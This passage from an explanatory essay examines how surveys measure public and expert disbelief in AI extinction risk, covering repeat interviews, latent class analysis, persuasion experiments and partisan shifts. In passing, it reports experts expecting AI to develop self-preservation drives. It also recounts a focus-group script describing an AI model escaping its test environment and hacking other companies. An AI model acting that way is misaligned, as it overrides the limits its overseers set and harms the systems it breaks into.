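Even 42 may be too high a count of the people who firmly reject the claim, because some could have chosen "certain" twice by chance. Converse's model, in which a hard core never changes its answers and everyone else answers at random, can be used to estimate how many did. If 29 people are the hard core and each of the other 131 has a 31% chance of choosing "certain" in any interview, about 41 of the 131 would choose it in the first interview and about 13 would choose it in both. Adding the hard core gives 70 and 42, which match the table. On this model, only 29 people, or 2.9% of all adults, firmly reject the claim.

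The model is too simple, as Converse's own data showed. Many people in the middle probably lean towards the same answer each time without being convinced of it, so more than 13 of the repeated answers could come from people whose views aren't firm. The estimate could also be too low, because some of the 18 people who went from certain to less sure may be firm rejecters who used the scale carelessly the second time. The pollster could reasonably report 4% with a note that the true share might be a few points lower or higher.

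A real survey would have to be larger. If only 60% of people returned, as in Graham's foreign aid survey, the pollster would need to start with about 1,700 adults to have 160 unconcerned people in both interviews. Even then, the 26% would have a margin of sampling error of about seven points either way. The pollster should also ask everyone the certainty question, because some people who are "not very concerned" may be just as sure that extinction won't happen.

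### Surveys about AI

The national polls described earlier interviewed each person once. When YouGov and Quinnipiac repeated a question, they compared one sample's total with another's, so their results provide only the totals in the table's bottom row and right-hand column, not the nine cells in the middle. Kestin and Soares collected confidence ratings at their Harvard event, but the audience had come to hear arguments about the risk, so any change in their answers would be better evidence of persuasion than of how firmly the public holds its views.

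It is unclear whether any survey has asked the general public how sure they are about extinction from AI and then asked the same people again. Without one, we can't tell how many of the 7% who told Public First that there was no risk would say so again. Graham's results give reason to expect that some wouldn't, but they come from questions about facts, and firmness varied too much between those questions to estimate how many.

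Such a survey wouldn't be difficult to run. Ipsos and YouGov both draw their samples from panels of people they can contact again, so either could repeat its extinction question with the same respondents a few weeks later and add a certainty scale.

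## The reasons people give, and the groups their answers form

A second interview can show that someone still disagrees with a statement about AI risk, but not which part they disagree with. Researchers can ask people for their reasons to learn more. They can also compare people's answers to many questions and group those who answer alike.

### Why people disagreed with the 2023 statement

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published the May 2023 statement on extinction. To agree with all of it, a person has to accept that AI poses some risk of extinction, that reducing this risk should be a global priority, and that the risk belongs alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone can accept the first claim and still object to the others.

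Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the CAIS statement on AI and 26% disagreed. It then asked 1,101 new people from Prolific whether they agreed with it and why. Its report *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the comments of the 342 who disagreed. One researcher sorted the comments by theme and another checked the results. A comment could count towards more than one theme.

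| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The 23.4% who wrote that AI won't cause extinction were about 80 people, or 7% of everyone in the survey. Although 31% of the sample disagreed with the statement, fewer than a quarter of them gave this reason. The true share of disbelievers is probably higher, because the researchers counted only explicit statements. They wouldn't have counted a comment that AI is "nothing to worry about", for example. Someone who wrote only about nuclear war might also think AI can't cause extinction but not have said so.

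About half of those who disagreed said that other problems mattered more, that AI wasn't a threat yet, or both. One called it "a little extreme" to compare AI to nuclear war, and others thought climate change was more urgent. People could give these reasons whether or not they believed AI could end the human race. Some who did reject that possibility still had concerns about AI. One wanted people to use and monitor it carefully, and another saw more danger in governments using it on their own people than in rogue AI.

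Younger and older people tended to disagree for different reasons. Among those who disagreed, 43% of the younger half and 28% of the older half mentioned other priorities, while 19% of the younger half and 28% of the older half wrote that AI wouldn't cause extinction. The second difference was barely statistically significant. If a larger sample confirms it, young and old people could disagree at the same rate but differ in how many believe AI wouldn't cause extinction.

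The "not yet" comments are the hardest to classify. One person didn't expect an extinction-level threat "within the next century", which amounts to rejecting any claim about extinction by 2100. Another had written a research paper in 1984 about AI destroying humanity and noted that, 39 years later, it hadn't happened. A third said that Siri couldn't reliably take dictation. These judgements partly depend on what AI could do in 2023, so the same person could agree with the statement a few years later without having reasoned badly or made up an answer the first time.

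Rethink Priorities was struck by how many people went straight from "AI can't do this now" to "we needn't worry now". That conclusion requires another premise, for example that there will be enough time to respond once AI becomes more capable. Some people may have assumed this without writing it down, and others may not have thought about it.

A few comments suggest that "disagree" was a hedged answer. One person couldn't see why someone wouldn't just shut off the computer running a dangerous AI, but admitted not fully understanding AI. Others were more certain and gave reasons that a researcher could check. One argued that companies can clearly control exactly what their AI does because they have managed to filter out illegal and sexual content, but companies can filter content without having that degree of control.

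People's stated reasons may not be why they answered as they did. They may dislike the statement for some other reason and find an argument when a researcher asks for one, as Rethink Priorities acknowledges. They may also have several reasons, so that refuting one wouldn't change their answer. A useful follow-up question would be, "If you learned that this reason was wrong, would you still disagree?" The sample also wasn't weighted to match the American population, so the themes are more informative than their exact shares.

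### What experts worry about most

In the summer of 2024, researchers at University College London (UCL) emailed almost 100,000 people who had written papers on AI, and about 8% replied. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to the focus on "long-term, speculative risks" in AI safety.

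The result shows that few researchers put existential risk first, but it doesn't show that the other 97% reject it. Likewise, the 93% who didn't put the threat to jobs first don't necessarily deny that AI threatens jobs. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, the median in the 2023 survey described earlier, could reasonably worry more about fraud that is already happening. Only 1.4% said that nothing about AI worried them.

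Even the 3% for existential risk depends on where the researchers drew the line between categories. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). One comment in the safety category warned that AGI was approaching and "we are not ready". Adding all of these to existential risk would give at most 12%, and less if some comments were counted in more than one category.

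Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment more often than those who didn't (5% vs. 1%), and named hype less often (2% vs. 10%). So some of the disagreement seems to be about how powerful AI will become rather than whether a very powerful AI would be dangerous.

Field surveyed experts about specific objections. Of the 1,090 people invited, 111 responded, most of them academics. Of those, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These views are compatible, and if everyone answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

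Field also tested whether sceptical experts knew the ideas behind the warnings. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Only 21% knew it fairly well or well, and 63% had at most heard of it. "Scalable oversight" means methods of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than humans. Among experts who knew that term, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those who knew it less well.

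Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. That is plausible, but people already worried about AI also have more reason to read the research. The survey included safety researchers from a fellowship programme, who would know the vocabulary from their work and may have chosen that work because they were worried. Only about 25 people knew either term well, so a handful of them could account for much of the difference. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23.

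People can hold an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of the experts expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, but far fewer knew the term. Of those who did, 29% (only about seven people) still thought that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, so unfamiliarity with the term evidently wasn't the reason for their view.

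### Four kinds of doubt

Researchers who study climate opinion group sceptics by what they doubt. Trend sceptics doubt that the world is warming. Cause sceptics accept the warming but doubt that people are causing it. Impact sceptics doubt that it will do much harm, and response sceptics doubt that anyone will act or that action will help.

These distinctions can considerably change the reported share of sceptics. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,524 Americans in March 2026, 12% said there was no solid evidence of warming, 22% put it down to natural patterns and 17% weren't sure, according to Puresource News. The share of "climate sceptics" is 12% if the term covers only trend sceptics, 34% if it also covers cause sceptics, and 51% if it covers the unsure as well.

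Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) describes the other two kinds of doubt in the same survey. Only a fifth of Republicans and Republican-leaning people said climate change was harming people. The title refers to doubt about governments' response, which someone can have while being extremely worried about the climate.

The objections to claims about AI can be arranged in a similar way.

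| Kind of doubt | About the climate | About AI | Nearest theme in the 2023 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | The world isn't warming | AI isn't becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity | Not yet, or not capable |
| Cause | The warming is natural | AI will stay under control, so any disaster will be people's doing | Control |
| Impact | The effects will be mild | AI will do harm but won't cause extinction | Not extinction |
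| Response | Action won't happen or won't help | Other problems deserve the effort more, or nobody can stop AI | Other priorities |

Only the impact row directly rejects the extinction claim. Doubts about the trend may concern the next ten years or all time. Doubts about the cause leave open whether people could use AI to wipe out humanity, which some would count as extinction from AI. The response row is compatible with any estimate of the risk, and it contains the most common theme in the comments. (The match there is loose, since thinking that another problem matters more isn't the same as thinking that action is futile.)

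Trend scepticism about AI is also a forecast that might prove right, whereas trend scepticism about the climate contradicts temperature records.

Field sorts objections into "priority", "technical" and "other", following a scheme by Yampolskiy. "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" is a priority objection in that scheme but belongs under "trend" in the table. Both classifications are defensible, because the sentence combines a forecast about AI with a judgement about what deserves attention. A pollster who wants to know which part people agree with would have to ask about each separately.

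### How latent class analysis finds groups

Latent class analysis is a statistical method for finding groups of people who answer a set of questions in similar ways. The groups are "latent", or hidden, because nobody asks people which one they belong to.

Suppose a pollster asks people whether they worry about AI taking jobs, invading privacy and escaping human control. She suspects that the public consists of two groups. A computer program starts with a guess about each group's size and how likely its members are to say yes to each question.

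| | Share of the public | Yes on jobs | Yes on privacy | Yes on control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Group B | 60% | 30% | 40% | 10% |

Someone answers yes, yes and no. A member of group A would give those answers with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216, and a member of group B with probability 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.108. Multiplying each probability by the relative size of its group gives 0.086 and 0.065, so the person has a 57% chance of belonging to group A and a 43% chance of belonging to group B.

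The computer does this for everyone, then uses the results to improve its guess. Group A's new size is the average of everyone's chance of belonging to it. Group A's new figure for jobs is the share of its members who said yes, with this person counting as 0.57 of a member. The computer repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. It also tries many starting guesses, because a poor one can lead to a poor result, and keeps the numbers that make the actual answers most probable.

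The calculation assumes local independence, meaning that group membership explains the whole connection between people's answers. Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if, within a group, knowing a person's answer about jobs doesn't help predict their answer about privacy.

The pollster still has to decide how many groups there are. Adding a group almost always improves the fit, just as a tailor with more sizes can fit more customers. Analysts therefore use scores that penalise complexity, such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

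BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + number of estimated figures × log of the sample size

The log-likelihood measures how probable the actual answers are under the model, and a lower BIC is better. The two-group example has seven estimated figures: six chances of saying yes and one group size, since the other group's size follows from the first. BIC helps the pollster choose the number of groups, but the pollster still chooses the questions before the analysis and names the groups afterward.

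### Ambivalent, ambiguous and indifferent

Bao, Krause and colleagues (2022), in *Whose AI?*, applied this method to a nationally representative survey of 2,700 Americans. Respondents rated how likely AI was to bring benefits such as a stronger economy, and harms such as lost jobs and threats to personal liberty. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, give the sizes of the five groups and date the survey to 2020.

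| Group | View of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Risks outweigh benefits | 33.3% |
| Ambivalent | High risks and high benefits | 28.5% |
| Tepid | Slightly more benefits than risks | 24.0% |
| Ambiguous | Moderate risks and moderate benefits | 7.5% |
| Indifferent | Low risks and low benefits | 6.6% |

The ambivalent, ambiguous and indifferent groups together make up 43% of the public, and all three would land near the middle of a single scale from bad to good. The nurse from the earlier example, who has strong considerations on both sides, would fit the ambivalent group. The bus driver, who has never thought about AI risk, might choose "somewhat likely" every time and end up in the ambiguous group with people who have a considered, moderate view.

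"Indifferent" is an odd name for people who rated most benefits and harms as unlikely, because the questions were about likelihood, not how much people cared. Someone who has studied AI and decided that both its promoters and its critics exaggerate would give the same answers, and might care a great deal. If any respondents reject claims about AI risk in general, some of them are probably in this group. Bao and colleagues didn't ask about extinction, so their groups can't show how many people reject the claim that AI could cause it.

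A later study by Bao and two colleagues compared the public with 2,352 AI scientists. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 41% of the scientists and 21% of the public were ambivalent, while 29% of the scientists and 46% of the public were ambiguous. Only 0.2% of the scientists were indifferent. Scientists seem less likely to give middling answers, and a Pew Research Center result is consistent with this. A third of the public were unsure whether AI would harm or benefit them personally. Among AI experts, 76% expected benefit and 15% expected harm, so at most 9% were unsure.

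The group labelled "ambiguous" made up 7.5% of the public in the 2022 study and 46% in the later one. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much. The later study used latent profile analysis, a related method that works with average ratings instead of the chance of each answer, and its groups were not identical to the earlier ones. Readers therefore need to check how the analysts defined two groups with the same name before comparing them.

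### Four groups in Pew's data

Rafe and colleagues wanted to know whether people who worry about AI also worry about dangerous driving. They used an August 2024 Pew survey of 5,255 Americans. Six of their nine questions asked how concerned people were about particular harms, such as biased decisions, impersonation and lost jobs. The other three covered AI regulation, trust in AI and excitement about it. They settled on four groups of respondents based on these answers.

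| Label | Share | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" about all six harms |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" about all six harms |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" about all six harms |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Least concerned, and most excited about AI |

The labels "ambivalent" and "sceptic" could easily mislead. In Rafe and colleagues' AI Ambivalent group, between 46% and 63% were "not too" or "not at all" concerned, depending on the harm, and 44% were more excited than concerned about AI. The researchers chose the name because the group's answers were spread widely across the scale, which they interpret as uncertainty. But a wide spread can also come from disagreement among people who are each sure, as with percentage estimates. Bao and colleagues used "ambivalent" for people who saw high risks and high benefits,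 most of whom would not fit Rafe and colleagues' group.

The Moderate Skeptics were typically somewhat concerned about every harm on the list, so they weren't sceptical that AI does harm. Of this group, 46% distrusted AI with important decisions, compared with 68% of the Concerned Pragmatists.

The number of groups was also partly a judgement. Rafe and colleagues tried up to seven, and the BIC improved each time. They stopped at four because the gains became smaller after that and because the five-group version included a group with only 1.5% of the sample, below the common minimum of 5%. That minimum is a sensible precaution against building theories on a few unusual responses, but it makes firm rejection harder to find. Firm rejecters are probably fewer than the 7% who told Public First that there was no risk, and a group that small could be absorbed into a larger one.

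The Extreme Alarm group also gave the most severe ratings to local driving hazards such as speeding and drivers using their phones. Rafe and colleagues take this as evidence that a person's worldview shapes their fears about many subjects. Another explanation is that some people choose the strongest answer on any scale. The local independence assumption failed for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions, and Rafe and colleagues attribute much of this to shared answer formats. This gives the second explanation some support, although both could be true.

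The same four groups appeared when Rafe and colleagues left out any one of the nine questions, though a group's share could shift by up to 8.5 percentage points. Analysing Republicans and Democrats separately also produced similar groups. The patterns in the answers are therefore fairly robust for this set of questions, but the names depend much more on the analyst's choice. Another analyst could call the same groups "very high", "high", "medium" and "mixed or low" concern, and few readers would then conclude that 17.5% of Americans are sceptics.

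### Splitting a rating into leaning and uncertainty

A different method is meant to measure uncertainty from the answers to a single question. Bhaduri (2025), in *Are individuals who are positive about artificial intelligence also more unsure?*, applied it to a spring 2024 Gallup survey of 5,835 American adults, who rated their concern about various uses of AI from 1 ("extremely concerned") to 4 ("not concerned at all").

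The model treats the ratings as a mixture of answers that follow a leaning and answers picked at random. The leaning works like three tosses of a biased coin, with heads standing for concern. Three heads give a rating of 1, two heads a 2, one head a 3 and no heads a 4. In the random part, each rating has a one-in-four chance. The probability of a rating r is then:

P(r) = π × L(r) + (1 − π) × 1/4

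Here L(r) is the chance of getting that rating from the coin tosses, and π is the weight of the leaning. The remaining weight, 1 − π, is the model's measure of uncertainty. A computer finds the coin's bias and the value of π that most closely reproduce the survey's results.

A coin that lands heads 75% of the time and a leaning with a weight of 68% best fit people's ratings of AI that creates art. The table shows what follows from these two numbers.

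| Rating | From the leaning | From random choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely concerned | 28% | 8% | 36% |
| Somewhat concerned | 29% | 8% | 37% |
| Not very concerned | 10% | 8% | 18% |
| Not concerned at all | 1% | 8% | 9% |

Uncertainty was by far the highest for art, at 32%. It was 2% for financial advice, about 5% for medical advice and hiring, and 12% for homework. Bhaduri concludes that people are surer of their views on uses that could change someone's life. Driving a car doesn't fit that pattern, since it can kill people but its uncertainty was 13%, slightly higher than for homework.

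A more serious problem is that the model can count firm rejection as uncertainty. The table attributes to random choice almost nine in ten of the answers from people who weren't concerned at all about AI art. But the model has only one coin for the whole public. If most people lean towards concern and a small minority are firmly unconcerned, the coin can't produce that minority, so the model counts most of them as random. A poll on extinction with a block of firm rejecters at one end of the scale could therefore appear to show widespread uncertainty.

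The survey didn't ask people how sure they were of these ratings, so "uncertainty" here means any variation that the coin in the model can't explain. It may include answers from people with no real opinion, careless answers and real disagreement. Researchers could check by also asking people how certain they are. If the people at the unpopular end of the scale turned out to be the surest, the model would be misclassifying firm views as guesses.

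### The Six Americas of climate opinion

The best-known grouping of this kind is about global warming. Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities developed it from a large national survey in 2008, which covered people's beliefs, worries, values, behaviour and policy preferences. George Mason University's *Global Warming’s Six Americas* describes the groups:

| Group | View of global warming |
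|---|---|
| Alarmed | Convinced that it is happening, human-caused and urgent |
| Concerned | Think it is human-caused and serious, but distant |
| Cautious | Haven't decided whether it is happening, human-caused or serious |
| Disengaged | Know little about it and rarely or never hear about it |
| Doubtful | Think it isn't happening or is a natural cycle, and give it little thought |
| Dismissive | Believe it isn't happening, human-caused or a threat, and mostly endorse conspiracy theories |

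Neither of the AI groupings separates the Disengaged, the Doubtful and the Dismissive. The bus driver would be Disengaged if the scheme were about AI. The Doubtful lean towards "no" but have little interest in the subject, so many might give a different answer later. The Dismissive come closest to firm rejection. Penn State's *Six Americas Continued* describes them as sure of their view, well informed by their own account and very unlikely to change their minds. It adds that not all of them are climate change deniers, because some accept that the climate is warming but not that humans are the cause.

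In December 2022, 22% of Americans were Doubtful or Dismissive about climate change, according to Climate Advocacy Lab, which collects research for climate campaigners. Only half of that group, 11% of Americans, were Dismissive, so campaigners would have been wrong to treat the whole group as convinced opponents.

The Disengaged, Doubtful and Dismissive groups have stayed about the same size over the past decade, while the Alarmed grew from 15% in 2014 to 26% in 2024. Those three groups may not have kept the same members, though.

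Researchers who can't use the long questionnaire now often sort people with a short one. Its four questions cover how important global warming is to them, how worried they are about it, and how much they think it will harm them personally and future generations. The short version is based on more than 18,000 people's answers to the longer surveys, which show how answers to these four questions usually relate to the rest. But it has no questions about whether global warming is happening or what causes it. Someone who accepts that it is happening and that humans cause it, but expects new technology to prevent the harm, could be classified as Dismissive.

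A short questionnaire on AI would make that mistake more likely, because many people who disagreed with the 2023 statement gave reasons unrelated to whether extinction was possible. It would need to ask about the extinction claim itself and how sure people are of their answer. To find a small group of firm rejecters, the researchers would also need a sample large enough to keep a group of 3% or 4% separate instead of merging it with similar groups.

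## Who changes their mind after arguments or political signals

Someone who firmly rejects the claim that AI will cause human extinction and someone who is unsure about it can give a pollster the same answer, but a good argument should change the unsure person's view more. Researchers can therefore ask people for an estimate before and after presenting the arguments, and treat a change as evidence that the person was unsure.

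This test can overstate the effect of an argument. People may raise their estimates because they can tell what the researcher hopes to hear, and extreme answers drift towards the middle without any argument. In the invented example of 160 unconcerned people, 28 of the 70 who were certain at first were no longer certain a month later, although nobody had tried to persuade them. If they had heard a lecture during that month, the lecturer might have wrongly credited it with all 28 changes.

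A control group that hears no argument lets researchers correct for drift. Suppose 40% of people who were certain change their answer without hearing an argument, and 45% change it after hearing one. Among people who didn't know, suppose the figures are 55% and 75%. The argument then accounts for 5 percentage points of change among the certain and 20 among the unsure. A control group doesn't correct for people wanting to please, because only those who heard the argument know which answer would please. Asking again weeks later, in a survey that people don't connect with the lecture, would help.

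Measuring change in percentage points can also make unsure people look more open than they are. Suppose three people agree that some new evidence is three times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, someone at 50% moves to 75%, the actuary moves from 2% to about 6%, and someone at 0.1% moves to 0.3%. All three gave the evidence the same weight, but the person who started at 50% moved more than a hundred times as many percentage points as the person who started at 0.1%. Comparing odds avoids this problem because each person's odds triple.

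Someone who changes their mind wasn't necessarily unsure before, either. A person who rejected the claim because they thought AI systems couldn't break out of a company's test environment should reconsider on learning that one has. The engineer, whose estimate runs from 0 to 50%, is unsure but might not change her estimate after a lecture because she had already heard all the arguments.

### An evening at Harvard

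On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. Kestin and Soares matched the before-and-after survey answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

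The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the two medians are the midpoints of adjacent ranges, 40–60% and 60–80%, so a few people moving up one range can raise the median by 20 points. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

| How much they had heard about the subject | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
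|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing.) The newcomers changed their estimates the most, and their starting points don't explain this, because all the groups began with similar estimates. This fits the prediction if people who know little about the subject are also unsure about it. But the engineer is very unsure despite knowing a lot, and a newcomer can be certain. People also rated their familiarity only after the event, when an hour of argument might have changed how much they thought they had known.

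Kestin and Soares could have tested this more directly by comparing people who were guessing with people who were confident, since people rated their confidence before the talk on a five-point scale that began at "pure guess". Instead, they report the changes by familiarity. They also say that a person's starting estimate didn't predict whether they would change it.

Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02, and the share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that these people's beliefs had really changed. Someone who wanted to please the speaker could have raised both answers, though the survey was anonymous.

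The audience probably included few firm rejecters. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched attendees already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The lowest range on the survey was "under 5%", which would include both the actuary and the teacher, so anyone who went from 0% to 4% would have counted as unmoved. Another 40 people filled in the first survey but had no matching second one, and anyone who walked out because they found the talk absurd would be among them. The study also had no control group.

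### Randomised exposure

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific. They randomly assigned people to see five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

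In the first experiment, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third, the rise was 0.25 points on the five-point scale and 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, though the latter was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. These effects are small, but reading five headlines is also much less exposure to the topic than an evening at Harvard.

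The question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so the ratings fall between the "could" and "will" versions of the claim. The averages also don't show whose views changed. An average rise of 0.28 might mean that 28 people in every hundred went up by one point, or that 14 went up by two. Because the experiments compared different groups rather than the same people before and after, the averages don't separate people who were unsure at first from those who rejected the claim.

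Field combined both methods in his survey of 111 AI experts. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned passages, then rated the statements again. Three passages were warnings about technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The fourth, from Wired, was about preventing malicious uses of AI and didn't mention extinction. The Wired passage is a better control than no passage, because every group reads about AI and knows that the researcher wants a reaction. But with only about 28 experts per passage, dividing each group into the unsure and the convinced would leave too few people to compare.

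The Existential Risk Observatory has tracked awareness over a longer period. The share of Americans in its surveys who named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the next survey. The Observatory did not assign respondents to read or avoid the news, and its surveys measure the total in each sample, not changes in individual answers.

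A deliberative poll would test the prediction better than any of these. Its organisers interview a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, then interview them again. This would include people like the teacher, who would never go to a talk about extinction. It is unclear whether anyone has run a deliberative poll on extinction from AI and reported separately on those who were unsure at the start. For now, the closest thing to evidence that unsure people change their views more comes from the Harvard newcomers, a group of 15 people who chose to attend.

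### Unconvincing or just remote?

Campaigners usually want to know which message works best, which is a different question from who believes it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

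Jobs scored highest and existential risk lowest. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

That doesn't show that people disbelieved it. Whether they believed all 18 messages or none, they had to pick some as the most compelling and others as the least. The test was also meant to find messages that would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition. Someone who fears extinction might think a petition about it pointless but still sign one about jobs.

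Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction is too remote from people's own lives, and that people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. In Jain's poll, most believers gave AI a low priority, which lends some support to the point about remoteness.

But remoteness doesn't fully explain the result. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, although they also concern mass death and few Americans have experienced such weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that worries about global security helped these messages. Another possible reason is that everyone knows the weapons exist, while many people doubt that AI could kill everyone. If so, disbelief explains part of the low score.

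Wording also affects a theme's score, since each theme had only three messages. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the score for the whole mental health theme. The simplest way to find out why extinction did badly would be to ask people who picked it as least compelling whether it seemed untrue, too distant or impossible to prevent.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. In July 2026, the script gave warnings by Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, the script described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't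 heard of the incident, and many were horrified and no longer found catastrophe implausible.

If that is right, many of the July conservatives had rejected an argument from authority rather than firmly rejecting the claim, and similar people responded to an example. A reasonable doubter might behave the same way. But Engagious gives no figures, and the second script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, which alone might have disarmed some people. The groups also heard a script written to persuade them, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted.

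### How an undecided person acquires a party line

The July result also suggests that it matters who gives the warning. Few people can assess arguments about advanced AI for themselves, so many rely on people they trust. If one party's leaders say that a claim is true and the other's say it is false, undecided supporters may adopt their side's answer. As their friends repeat it, they may come to see it as what people like them believe. The Public Affairs Act experiment showed how easily people adopt their side's answer, since a politician's name was enough to make them take sides on a law that didn't exist.

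On 14 September 2026, President Trump called the risks of AI a hoax and efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He was responding to Amodei, whose essay two days earlier had called for slower development, and to Altman and Musk, who also wanted more government oversight. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Trump that there was too much alarm (Business Standard, *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*). Trump compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he also calls a hoax.

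Calling a claim a hoax means that the people making it are lying, not just wrong. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to ignore the next warning too, since liars would issue it whether or not the danger was real. By Bayes' rule, a warning that is about equally likely in either case leaves a person's estimate of the danger about the same. Calling AI risk a hoax could therefore make people reject it more firmly without giving them any argument about AI.

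Trump also urged some caution, telling a conference by telephone that day that "we have to be a little bit careful", according to CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax': President Trump Pushes Back Against AI Alarmism*. The same article reports that members of both parties support a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. Republicans who were unsure about extinction could therefore find someone in their party to follow on either side.

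### The party gap before September

The parties began to diverge on AI well before Trump's posts. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) compares how people felt about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Feeling about AI in daily life | Republicans, 2023 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2023 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 59% | 49% | 46% | 56% |
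| Equally concerned and excited | 31% | 40% | 40% | 34% |
| More excited than concerned | 9% | 10% | 12% | 9% |

The share of Republicans who were more concerned fell by ten points, and nearly all of that went to the middle answer rather than to enthusiasm. Among Democrats, the share giving the middle answer fell and the share who were more concerned rose. So if mixed opinions were becoming firmer, they were doing so only among Democrats.

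Concern changed mainly among liberal Democrats, where it rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, where it fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties barely changed. This is consistent with people following political leaders, since committed partisans tend to pay them the most attention. But liberals might have reached the same view independently, for example because they distrust large technology companies.

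Pew's figures on jobs give a rough idea of what happened to people with no view. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% to 75%. The share who gave no forecast, mostly because they weren't sure, fell from 19% to 13%. Among Republicans, the share who gave no forecast hardly changed, from 13% to 14%. The drop in Democrats giving no forecast can therefore account for at most about a third of the rise in those expecting fewer jobs. The rest reflects fewer Democrats expecting little difference or more jobs. These are changes in totals, so individuals may have moved in other ways.

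These findings don't cover extinction. The evidence on that was less clear at the start of 2026, and which party looked more worried depended on the question. Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychological research and tools, had found no significant link between politics and overall concern about AI in data from October 2025. In Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, a poll that ended on 2 March 2026, 58% of Republicans and 61% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters. But YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race.

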